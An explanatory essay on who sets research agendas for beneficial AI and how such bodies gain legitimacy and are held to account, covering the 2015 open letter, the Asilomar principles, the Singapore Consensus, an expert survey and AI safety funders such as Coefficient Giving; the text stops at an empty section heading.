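# Who should set research agendas for beneficial AI, and how they can be held accountable

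## What does it mean to set a research agenda for beneficial AI?

A research agenda is a ranked or selective list of questions that a body wants studied, either written down or implied by what the body funds. An agenda-setting body is any group whose choices steer what others research, such as the organisers of an open letter, a funder, a company, a government institute or a scientific panel. Beneficial AI, which a 2015 open letter proposed as an aim for AI researchers, means artificial intelligence whose effects are good for people in general. The phrase does not specify who judges what is good, so disputes about these agendas draw on long-standing debates in political theory about what gives a body the right to decide for others (legitimacy), when it must answer for its decisions (accountability) and what it takes to stand for other people (representation).

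Written agendas for AI research differ in breadth and in whether they rate topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda, set out five technical problems, as listed in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025): negative side effects, reward hacking (a system earns its reward without doing the intended task), scalable oversight (people supervise work that they cannot check in full), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is broader. It merges earlier lists from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from government bodies in Britain and the United States, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a meeting in April 2025. It selects topics without ranking them. A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus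 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in August 2026. For *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated 105 areas of technical research on importance and tractability (how readily more work would bring progress) so that readers could compare them.

An agenda can also exist without any document. Suppose a foundation has $20 million for AI research and can run only one of two grant programmes. Its control programme would fund work on keeping highly capable AI systems under human control, to prevent extreme risks, meaning possible AI harms on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Its harms programme would study present harms, the damage that deployed systems already do through discrimination, fraud or unsafe advice. By choosing one, the trustees would set a research agenda, even if they never published their priorities. The two programmes resemble an existing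 division in AI research. *Mind the Gap!* treats AI safety and AI ethics as distinct fields that share much of their vocabulary but differ in motivation and scope.

### Agendas and policy demands

A research agenda concerns what to study, while a policy demand concerns what to allow, require or forbid. For example, "Which tests reveal that a model is deceiving its users?" is an agenda item, and "No company may release a model that fails such a test" is a policy demand. Researchers complete an agenda item by producing a finding or a method, but a policy demand succeeds only when someone with power over others changes a rule.

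Real research agendas mix research questions with policy demands. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda with contributors from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, lists "Enhanced government background checks for sensitive AI lab personnel" among its highly ranked areas. Researchers can study whether such checks would reduce theft or sabotage, but the claim that governments should carry them out is a policy demand. A person can support the research while opposing the checks.

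Research agendas and policy influence each other. *Strengthening Research and Practice in Community Health Systems* describes research agendas as one way to put policy goals into effect. In its example, the United Nations' development goals, governments set the goals and the agenda directs scarce resources towards them. Research also widens or narrows what governments can later do, since a regulator cannot require a safety test that nobody has developed. The foundation's trustees can therefore affect which laws are practical without demanding any law. If they fund only the control programme, lawmakers may find in five years that they have good tests for loss of control but poor ones for discrimination.

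### Why a choice of questions is partly a choice of values

If money, skilled people, computing power and time were unlimited, the foundation would run both programmes and nobody would need to rank them. Because these resources are limited, it has to compare the programmes, and facts alone are not enough to decide between them.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the control programme would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, and the harms programme would almost certainly save 500 people from fatal errors in medical advice. The control programme would then save 1,000 lives in expectation (a billion times one in a million), about twice as many as the harms programme. A trustee who wants to save the most lives in expectation picks the control programme. Another trustee accepts these figures but picks the harms programme, because she thinks near-certain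 help for people already in danger comes first. A third might doubt the one-in-a-million estimate, because there is no record of past AI disasters to calculate it from. Better research might settle the third trustee's doubt, but no experiment would settle the disagreement between the first two, who accept the same figures.

The choice of criterion also matters in practice. *AI Security Priorities* drew up one top ten by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, and only two areas appeared in both. Experts supplied the knowledge for each list, but expertise in the field is not enough to choose between the criteria, and in this case that choice determined most of the result. The paper kept areas from both lists, which a foundation with money for only one programme could not do.

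The word "beneficial" leaves open who should benefit. It could mean the largest total benefit or improvement for those who are worst off, and it might or might not include people born a century from now. Health researchers have faced the same problem. *A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level* lists efficiency, equity, severity of disease and protection of the vulnerable among the considerations that conflict. It concludes that a society with many moral outlooks will never fully agree on the right outcome, so it emphasizes how people reach the decision. But a fair procedure can still produce a poor agenda, so *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) reviews debates about both substantive criteria and process.

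*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues against letting an AI choose research questions, even if it understood human values perfectly and could calculate an agenda from them. The paper acknowledges that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and that tools for aggregating preferences could improve on that. But it holds that values are not settled facts, and that decisions about priorities get their authority from human deliberation, however well a machine could predict the outcome. This is a philosophical claim, and a reader who cares only about results has no reason to accept it. Anyone who does accept it needs to know who may take part in the deliberation and who may end it.

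### The bodies that set agendas

Bodies that set research agendas differ in what they can offer or withhold, and in whether anyone can dismiss their decision-makers. The table shows the usual pattern, though charters and national laws vary.

| Body | What it mainly controls | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers of an open letter | Attention | Usually nobody outside the group |
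| Private foundation | Money | The board can dismiss staff; many boards choose their own members |
| AI company | Staff, computing power, money | Managers, and above them directors and shareholders |
| Government institute or public funder | Money, staff, official standing, sometimes computing power | Ministers or agency heads, who answer to a legislature or to voters |
| International scientific panel, such as the UN's panel on AI | Official standing, attention | The appointing body or its member states, where the rules allow |

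Attention seems to be the weakest of these resources because nobody has to follow a letter or a list of recommendations, though it can still influence how people use the money and staff they control. Computing power has a more direct effect because without it, a researcher may be unable to run an experiment on a large model, even one that a list recommends.

Removal is only one way to constrain a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's list of seven mechanisms, which includes courts, funders, markets, peers, reputation and removal by superiors. Several of these don't apply to the imaginary foundation. It has its own endowment, sells nothing and appoints its own trustees, so outsiders have few ways to constrain it other than the law and its reputation.

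### Legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, every AI researcher in a country might accept a foundation's choices out of habit or hope of a grant. This would give the foundation sociological legitimacy, which a survey could measure, but showing that it has the right to choose would still require an argument.

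Some theorists resist such a clean separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports David Beetham's objection to Max Weber, the sociologist who defined legitimacy in terms of belief. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, so an observer has to examine people's standards as well as their approval. In his view, researchers who think public benefit should guide funding could find the foundation illegitimate by their own standards, even though they had never complained.

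Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice or wisdom. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who disagree about what is best still need institutions they can all support, and that they would have none if they insisted on full justice. They tie legitimacy to content-independent reasons, which are reasons to go along with a decision whatever it is. A researcher who favours the harms programme has such a reason if she ought to respect the trustees' choice even when they pick the control programme, though she can still criticise it.

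Theories of legitimacy built for states fit a foundation awkwardly, though, because a foundation does not rule anybody. Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, proposes a less demanding idea, that a legitimate institution of any kind has the right to function without coercive interference. A foundation almost certainly has this right, because nobody may shut it down merely for preferring one lawful research topic to another. But critics of agenda-setting bodies dispute a much larger right, the right to decide for other people what their problems are. *Legitimacy beyond the state* (Adams, Scherz and Schmelzle, 2019) holds that an institution's purpose and context shape the standards it must meet, which suggests how to place bodies between these extremes. On this view, a foundation that says it is pursuing its donors' interests needs less justification than one that announces the priorities of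 humanity.

The larger right might come from the same sources as the legitimacy of democratic governments. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, names two, using Abraham Lincoln's wording. Input legitimacy is government by the people, which means that decisions should start from the real preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy is government for the people, which means that decisions should solve shared problems and serve the common interest. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process between input and output, which she judges by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

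For the foundation, input depends on who takes part, such as whether it consulted job applicants whom an algorithm had rejected or only computer scientists. Throughput depends on the procedure: whether the trustees published their criteria, recorded their reasons and kept a colleague from voting on a grant to her own laboratory. Output depends on whether the research made AI better for people.

Schmidt argues that input and output can sometimes make up for each other, as when good policies compensate for low participation. Good throughput, meaning a well-run process, does not make up for bad results or missing participation, but a corrupt or biased process casts doubt on everything else. If a trustee steered the $20 million to a friend, a wide public consultation beforehand would not make the decision legitimate. Schmidt developed this theory for the European Union and did not measure it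 in research funding, but the asymmetry is plausible wherever outsiders have to trust a process they did not run.

Two features of AI research make the scheme harder to apply. First, the control programme's output is hard to observe, because a disaster that never happens looks the same whether the research prevented it or the danger was never real. Defenders of such a programme therefore cannot rely on results alone and have to say more about participation and procedure. Second, it is hard to say who the "people" are. Scharpf points out that democratic legitimacy presupposes a group that regards itself as a "we", and that it weakens when choices in one territory affect people in another who had no part in them. The foundation's trustees may be in California while the systems they study, or fail to study, give medical advice in Lagos.

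### Accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People also use the word loosely for almost any virtue in an organisation, but the narrow definition makes it possible to check whether accountability exists.

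Suppose that the foundation's rules oblige its trustees to appear each year before a council of researchers and members of the public. The trustees explain why they chose the control programme, the council questions them and publishes a verdict, and it can block the programme's renewal. This arrangement meets every part of the definition. Small changes would break it:

- If the trustees only post their reasons on a website, they offer transparency. No particular forum has to examine what they wrote.
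- If they consult the public before choosing, they offer participation. Bovens keeps this separate because accountability comes mainly after the act, when there is conduct to justify.
- If the council can question the trustees but nothing can follow from its verdict, the trustees have supplied information without being held to account.

For Bovens, consequences can be informal. Public embarrassment can be enough, as can a critical report that leads another body to act, and the possibility of consequences matters more than whether the forum ever imposes them. The forum also doesn't have to be the party that gave the actor its power, as when courts judge officials they did not appoint. People harmed by AI could therefore serve as a forum for the foundation, even though they never delegated anything to its trustees.

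Theorists disagree about how much weight to put on sanctions. Jane Mansbridge, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on representation, observes that sanctions often fail and that it can be more efficient to select people who already want what those they serve want. Accountability then consists mostly of explanation and two-way discussion, with sanctions in the background. This depends on whether the selection can be trusted. Mansbridge's model suits a foundation whose trustees share the aims of the people affected, but here the trustees choose one another, and those people have no part in the selection. Unless the trustees face some outside consequence, the people affected would have to take it on faith that the trustees share their aims.

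### Representation

Agenda-setting bodies often describe themselves as representative, which can mean several things. *The Concept of Representation* (Hanna Pitkin, 1967) distinguishes four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a test for each.

Formalistic representation concerns how a representative gained her position (authorisation) and whether the people she represents can sanction her or make her respond (accountability). It includes no standard for how well she does the job. Descriptive representation means that she resembles them in appearance, interests or experience. Symbolic representation depends on whether they accept her as standing for them. Substantive representation depends on whether her actions advance their interests.

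Suppose the foundation responds to criticism by giving a board seat to a woman whom a faulty hiring algorithm once rejected. She represents other rejected applicants descriptively, because she shares their experience. She does not represent them formally, because the trustees chose her and the applicants can neither instruct nor dismiss her. Whether she represents them symbolically depends on what they think of her appointment, and nobody has asked them. Whether she represents them substantively depends on how she argues and votes, and a trustee without her experience might serve them better. The foundation can truthfully call its board more representative than before, but its critics are right that the applicants still have no representative they chose.

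A claim to represent people can be valid without an election. The encyclopedia notes that charities, companies and international organisations now routinely speak and act for people who never voted for them. It also says that any act of representation leaves some interests and views unvoiced. The omission is unusual in the control programme because its supporters may say they act for future generations, who cannot authorise a trustee or tell her that she has misunderstood them. A claim to represent future generations has to rest on acting in their interests, and only people alive today, who may have competing interests, can question it.

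## How do expert groups draw up lists of research priorities?

AI researchers have made shared lists of priorities by meeting and signing a common text, by merging earlier lists into one document, and by rating topics in a survey. With each method, a small group decides whom to invite and what to put in the first draft, and everyone else responds to that draft.

### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter that grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute, a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, organised the meeting, and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 people on the scientific organising committee. Three had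 founded the AI company DeepMind, one directed research at Google and one worked at Microsoft. The other six were academics, including the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and the businessman Elon Musk. To encourage candour, the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders can read the programme and many of the slides but cannot find out who objected to which priority or how strongly.

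The letter is only a few paragraphs long and leaves the details to a longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the paper with input from people at the conference. Two of the local organisers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, contributed much to the first version, and the many people who commented included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

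The short-term priorities cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Economists would forecast which jobs AI will automate and study policies for people who lose work. Lawyers and ethicists would examine autonomous weapons, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. Computer scientists would work on four problems: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that a system meeting those requirements does not still behave badly), security against attackers, and human control once the system is running. Russell and colleagues illustrate a failure of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term priorities apply the same four problems to AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. They include checking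 a system that rewrites itself and designing one that does not resist shutdown.

Researchers disagreed widely about whether such AI would arrive in the foreseeable future. Without settling the question, Russell and colleagues compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who doubted that AI would improve itself explosively but still wanted more research on preventing unexpected behaviour.

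The insurance argument supports spending something on long-term risks, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether the money should come from research on unemployment. The paper doesn't help a funder decide, because it presents its topics as examples, without ranks or budgets. A labour economist with no interest in superhuman AI and a researcher who worried about little else could both sign the letter. Even so, the paper has no heading for discrimination by deployed systems, and it mentions race, class and gender only when discussing income gaps from automation.

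The letter came out soon after the conference, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre whose staff attended. On 1 February 2015, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaders had recently signed it. The letter's web page is now dated 28 October 2015, but the letter was first published before then. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it that winter, and the web page now counts 11,251 signatures. The early signatories included many leading AI researchers, but an editor's note in *AI Magazine* (2015) adds that others described themselves as filmmakers, students or health-care professionals, so the total is a poor measure of support among AI researchers. People also dispute whom such letters represent.

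Musk soon gave the institute $10 million to distribute, and it invited proposals on topics that closely matched the paper's, as well as on outreach and centres for AI policy. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that by August the institute had received over 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. Musk's gift could cover about a tenth of that, so the people who chose among the applications had to rank work that the letter had left unranked.

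The conference also influenced Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to arguments about AI risk. They paused their review when they learned of the conference and finished it after attending. They were unsure how many of the letter's signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. GiveWell reasoned that if signatories did mean to, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without a public disclaimer and had perhaps never examined the question, which was also a reason to prepare for the risk. On this reasoning, a signature strengthened the case for concern whatever the signatory believed, so a funder could learn little from the letter about what experts thought.

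### The Asilomar principles

Two years later the institute tried to measure agreement more directly. In January 2017 it brought leaders from universities and companies to Asilomar, in California, to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into draft principles.
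2. Before the meeting they surveyed attendees, then revised the draft heavily.
3. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles. They added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version.
5. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

This threshold is demanding because, in a meeting of 100 people, any 11 could block a principle by withholding support. The rule protected minority views among attendees, but it did not protect people the organisers had not invited. It also favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons.

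The principle on "capability caution", for example, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts do not agree on them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the sentence but said it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, an idea he regarded as a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Both men signed the principles, but they would probably have given a funder very different answers about what to study first.

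Many of the principles do not concern research. One, for example, is a policy demand that countries avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, called the meeting "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. A committee of the California State Assembly later analysed a resolution about the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, about half as many as the 2015 letter.

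### The Singapore Consensus

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), an expert planning committee of eight, drafted the Singapore Consensus from existing work. They drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 33 governments, and added material from more than a dozen other sources, including agendas by three AI companies. All the participants in the April meeting received the draft, commented on it in writing and in person, and saw several rounds of changes. Twelve days after the meeting, Singapore's AI safety institute posted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a "living document" that remained open to comments.

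The participants included staff of the largest American AI companies, officials from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They spoke for themselves, not for their employers. This mix of participants is the document's main achievement, because competing companies and rival governments seldom agree on a text about AI.

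The method favours people who have already written an agenda. AI companies employ researchers who publish agendas, so the committee had their priorities before the meeting began. A patients' group with complaints about medical chatbots would probably have had no agenda to merge, so its concerns could have entered the list only if a participant raised them.

Song and colleagues sort the topics into three areas:

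- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and field studies of AI's present effects on work, inequality, privacy and mental health.
- Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result.
- Control covers monitoring and intervention after release, along with research on how society can adapt to AI.

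The committee left out research on AI policy and concentrated on general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of tasks. The agenda therefore largely excludes a narrow hiring algorithm that rejects qualified applicants, though the field studies of inequality might cover a chatbot that did the same.

Parts of the document come from the 2015 paper. The section on development uses the same pair of questions, "did I build the right system?" and "did I build the system right?", and repeats a quotation about society rejecting unsafe autonomous agents. Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee, and Tegmark also coordinated the writing. When a topic appears in both documents, researchers in 2025 may have reached the same conclusion independently, or some of the same people may simply have drafted both.

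The committee aimed to set down points of broad agreement. To help reach them, it defined its terms for use in the document only, without claiming that its definitions were better than others. It also highlighted "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing research, and compared them to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. Where experts plainly disagreed, it treated the disagreement as a reason for research. For example, it reported that some experts find loss of control implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. It then called for better methods of assessing the risk. The committee described the main positions but did not report how many participants held each one or which proposals it turned down.

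*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a summary of research priorities by policy area. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, the new edition also responds to a rise in misuse and incidents, and a companion report covers the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Ranking topics by survey

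A survey can assign numbers to each topic. For *Expert Survey*, Joe O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of 105 technical areas from published overviews. About 15 experts suggested changes before the team finalized the list. The team deliberately excluded research on policy and on the social context of AI.

The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom they had found through key papers in these areas. Only 53 took part, about one in ten. Each chose the categories they knew and marked their agreement with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable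 progress. The team then calculated a "promise" score, which can reach 25:

promise = average importance × average tractability

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest, and theories of how neural networks learn ranked lowest. The table lists the four highest and three lowest areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
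| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Why very large networks can still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
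| Hidden tendencies of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| How training algorithms search for solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The scores are less precise than they look. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had answered "neutral", a 3, average importance would have dropped to 4.50 and promise to about 19.13, moving the area from first place to a tie for fourth. The order of the top few areas is much easier to explain by chance than the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

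The definitions also affected the ranking. Respondents gave the protection of access to AI models 4.75 for importance, one of the highest ratings in the survey, but it came 44th because they gave it only 2.75 for tractability, meaning they doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. A government with $500 million to spend over ten years would need to survey experts again. The harm threshold could also lower scores. An algorithm that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants may kill nobody and cost far less than $10 billion, so research on it could score low even with respondents who considered it urgent.

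O'Brien and colleagues did not score 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They had spread their invitations fairly evenly across the field and later contacted 45 more specialists in categories with few replies, but too few answered. Among respondents who gave their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science, which the team suggests may have skewed answers towards topics popular in those fields. The harm threshold may also have put some specialists off, though we cannot tell from the survey.

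Respondents might also have favoured their own work, since the instructions told them to rate areas they knew. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check this. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. The team takes this as a strong sign that funders have good opportunities, but it could equally mean that researchers think well of their own specialities. The team advises readers to treat the results as directional, yet also suggests that the US Congress and federal agencies consider funding the highest-ranked areas, some of which were rated by only three or four people.

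The survey, however, measured disagreement about each topic using variance, the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean. Sixteen people rated the importance of research on finding hidden capabilities in AI models, and the variance was only 0.38. Twelve rated the importance of research on AI designs that could be proved safe. Their average was 3.92, close to "agree", but the variance was 2.63, which is possible with that average only if at least one person chose "strongly disagree". A conference statement that most experts supported such research would have been true but would have hidden this disagreement.

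### What each method reveals about disagreement

The methods differ in how much of the disagreement among participants reaches the reader.

| Method | What readers can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Conference and open letter (2015) | Who signed | Which topics each person supported, and who declined to sign |
| Conference and vote (2017) | Principles with at least 90% support | Proposals that failed, and how people understood the ones that passed |
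| Synthesis (2025) | The main positions on some disputed questions | How many people held each position, and what the drafters rejected |
| Survey (2025) | Average ratings, number of raters and variance | Most of the reasons for the ratings, and the views of people who did not reply |

Suppose the trustees of the imaginary foundation consult these documents before choosing between their control programme and their harms programme. The 2015 paper supports long-term research on control and research on unemployment and privacy. The Singapore Consensus includes tests for loss of control and studies of AI's present effects. Neither document helps the trustees choose between the programmes. The survey gives a promise score of 17 to methods for controlling AI models that people cannot trust, but it gives no score to fairness because too few fairness specialists answered the questionnaire. If the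 trustees read the missing score as a low one, they would choose the control programme.

Counting how many lists include each topic would lead the trustees to overestimate the agreement. The Singapore committee shared members with the group behind the 2015 paper, and both the committee and the survey team drew on an overview of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues. The four lists therefore provide less evidence than they would if the groups had worked separately.

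The published results don't clearly show why people disagreed. A researcher might give a topic a low rating because she expects the work to fail, or because she thinks other harms matter more. More evidence could change her mind in the first case but perhaps not in the second. The survey largely removed the second kind of disagreement by defining severe harm in advance. This made the ratings easier to compare, but respondents could not use their scores to reject the definition. In a discussion, they could have objected to it and others could have replied.

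The Asilomar procedure was the most likely to show how much participants disagreed and why, because it combined discussion with surveys before and after. But the institute's account of the meeting gives only the 90% threshold and the principles that passed. The organisers could have shown which proposals narrowly failed, and why, by also publishing the support for every competing version and the main objections.

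## How do funders, companies and governments decide what gets studied?

The organizations that control money, jobs, computing power and access to advanced AI models make most of the decisions about what gets studied, even when experts have listed research priorities. Private foundations tend to explain their choices more openly than AI companies do, so outsiders know more about how foundations decide.

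### How concentrated is philanthropic funding?

A few donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, covers eleven funders. The table shows its estimates for the seven it expects to give the most in 2026. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents and count only AI safety work.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
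|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the eleven funders' total in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because Longview is growing faster and the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. The three largest funders account for roughly nine-tenths of the total in both years.

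The estimates are rough. The compiler doubled Longview's total for the first half of 2026 to estimate the full year, and inferred the OpenAI Foundation's figure from $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Some money also appears twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another. But the errors would have to be very large to change the overall picture.

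Counting funders also overstates how independent they are of one another. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the 2015 conference, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders. If ten donors follow the same adviser's recommendations, a researcher whom the adviser rejects loses all ten chances of funding.

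A successful applicant can still draw on several funders. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund supported by an association of AI companies. Having several backers protects the group if one changes its mind, but it does less for a topic that all of them consider unimportant.

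### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a little below the bulletin's estimate. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

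Coefficient Giving's employees choose most of its grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

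A single employee can therefore have considerable influence over the field. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of the organisation's staff, says a newly hired AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The lower figure is about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes in a year.

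The post describes three ways Coefficient Giving finds projects, which give outsiders different amounts of influence. Researchers can send in proposals, often in response to a published call, though the grantmaker may reshape them. Past grantees can have their funding renewed and increased. Staff can also identify a gap, decide what kind of organisation should fill it, recruit a founder and help set it up. An open call lets a researcher unknown to the staff suggest a question they had not considered, whereas staff who create an organisation choose the question before any researcher is involved. Coefficient Giving has shifted towards creating organisations, and closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff had more time for this work.

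Even in an open call, the funder limits what researchers can study before anyone applies. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10–30 million on AI and global health. It covers research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, but excludes projects to build new AI tools for particular health problems. A doctor in Nairobi might qualify with a study of how chatbots affect her patients, but not with a project to build them a better chatbot. Coefficient Giving therefore pays for some research on who benefits from AI, though even $30 million would equal only 3% of the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety this year.

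Coefficient Giving defends making grants quickly by pointing to how fast AI is advancing. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and grow before then. If so, a careful grant made two years from now could be worth less than a hasty one made today. The head is uncertain about this forecast. Most of the organisation's AI teams spread their work across a range of possible arrival dates, but one team plans specifically for an early arrival.

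Coefficient Giving's other defence is its expertise. It has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has seen their results, and has private information about grantees that a newcomer lacks. A reader who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund questioned how much this experience matters. That fund asks people to investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. If they do it well, he argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to find more grantmakers easily, and if they do it badly, the fund should stop. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that judging applications takes much less time and knowledge than working out what a field lacks and finding someone to provide it. He added that some groups that seem underfunded are waiting for a review, or could use more money but not as well as others could.

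This reply makes a convincing case that the work is difficult, but it does not show that the grantmakers' priorities are right. A grantmaker can know which laboratory will complete a project without knowing whether that project matters more than another. Experience may also improve their judgement only slowly, because results in this field are so hard to observe. Another reader thought that the organisation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

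Grantmakers could also have a financial interest in the companies that their policy work affects. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants that published a later version of the funder table, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, keeps a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. It said the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Giving away the shares removes one conflict of interest, but a grantmaker who spent years promoting a line of research may still want it to succeed.

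### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

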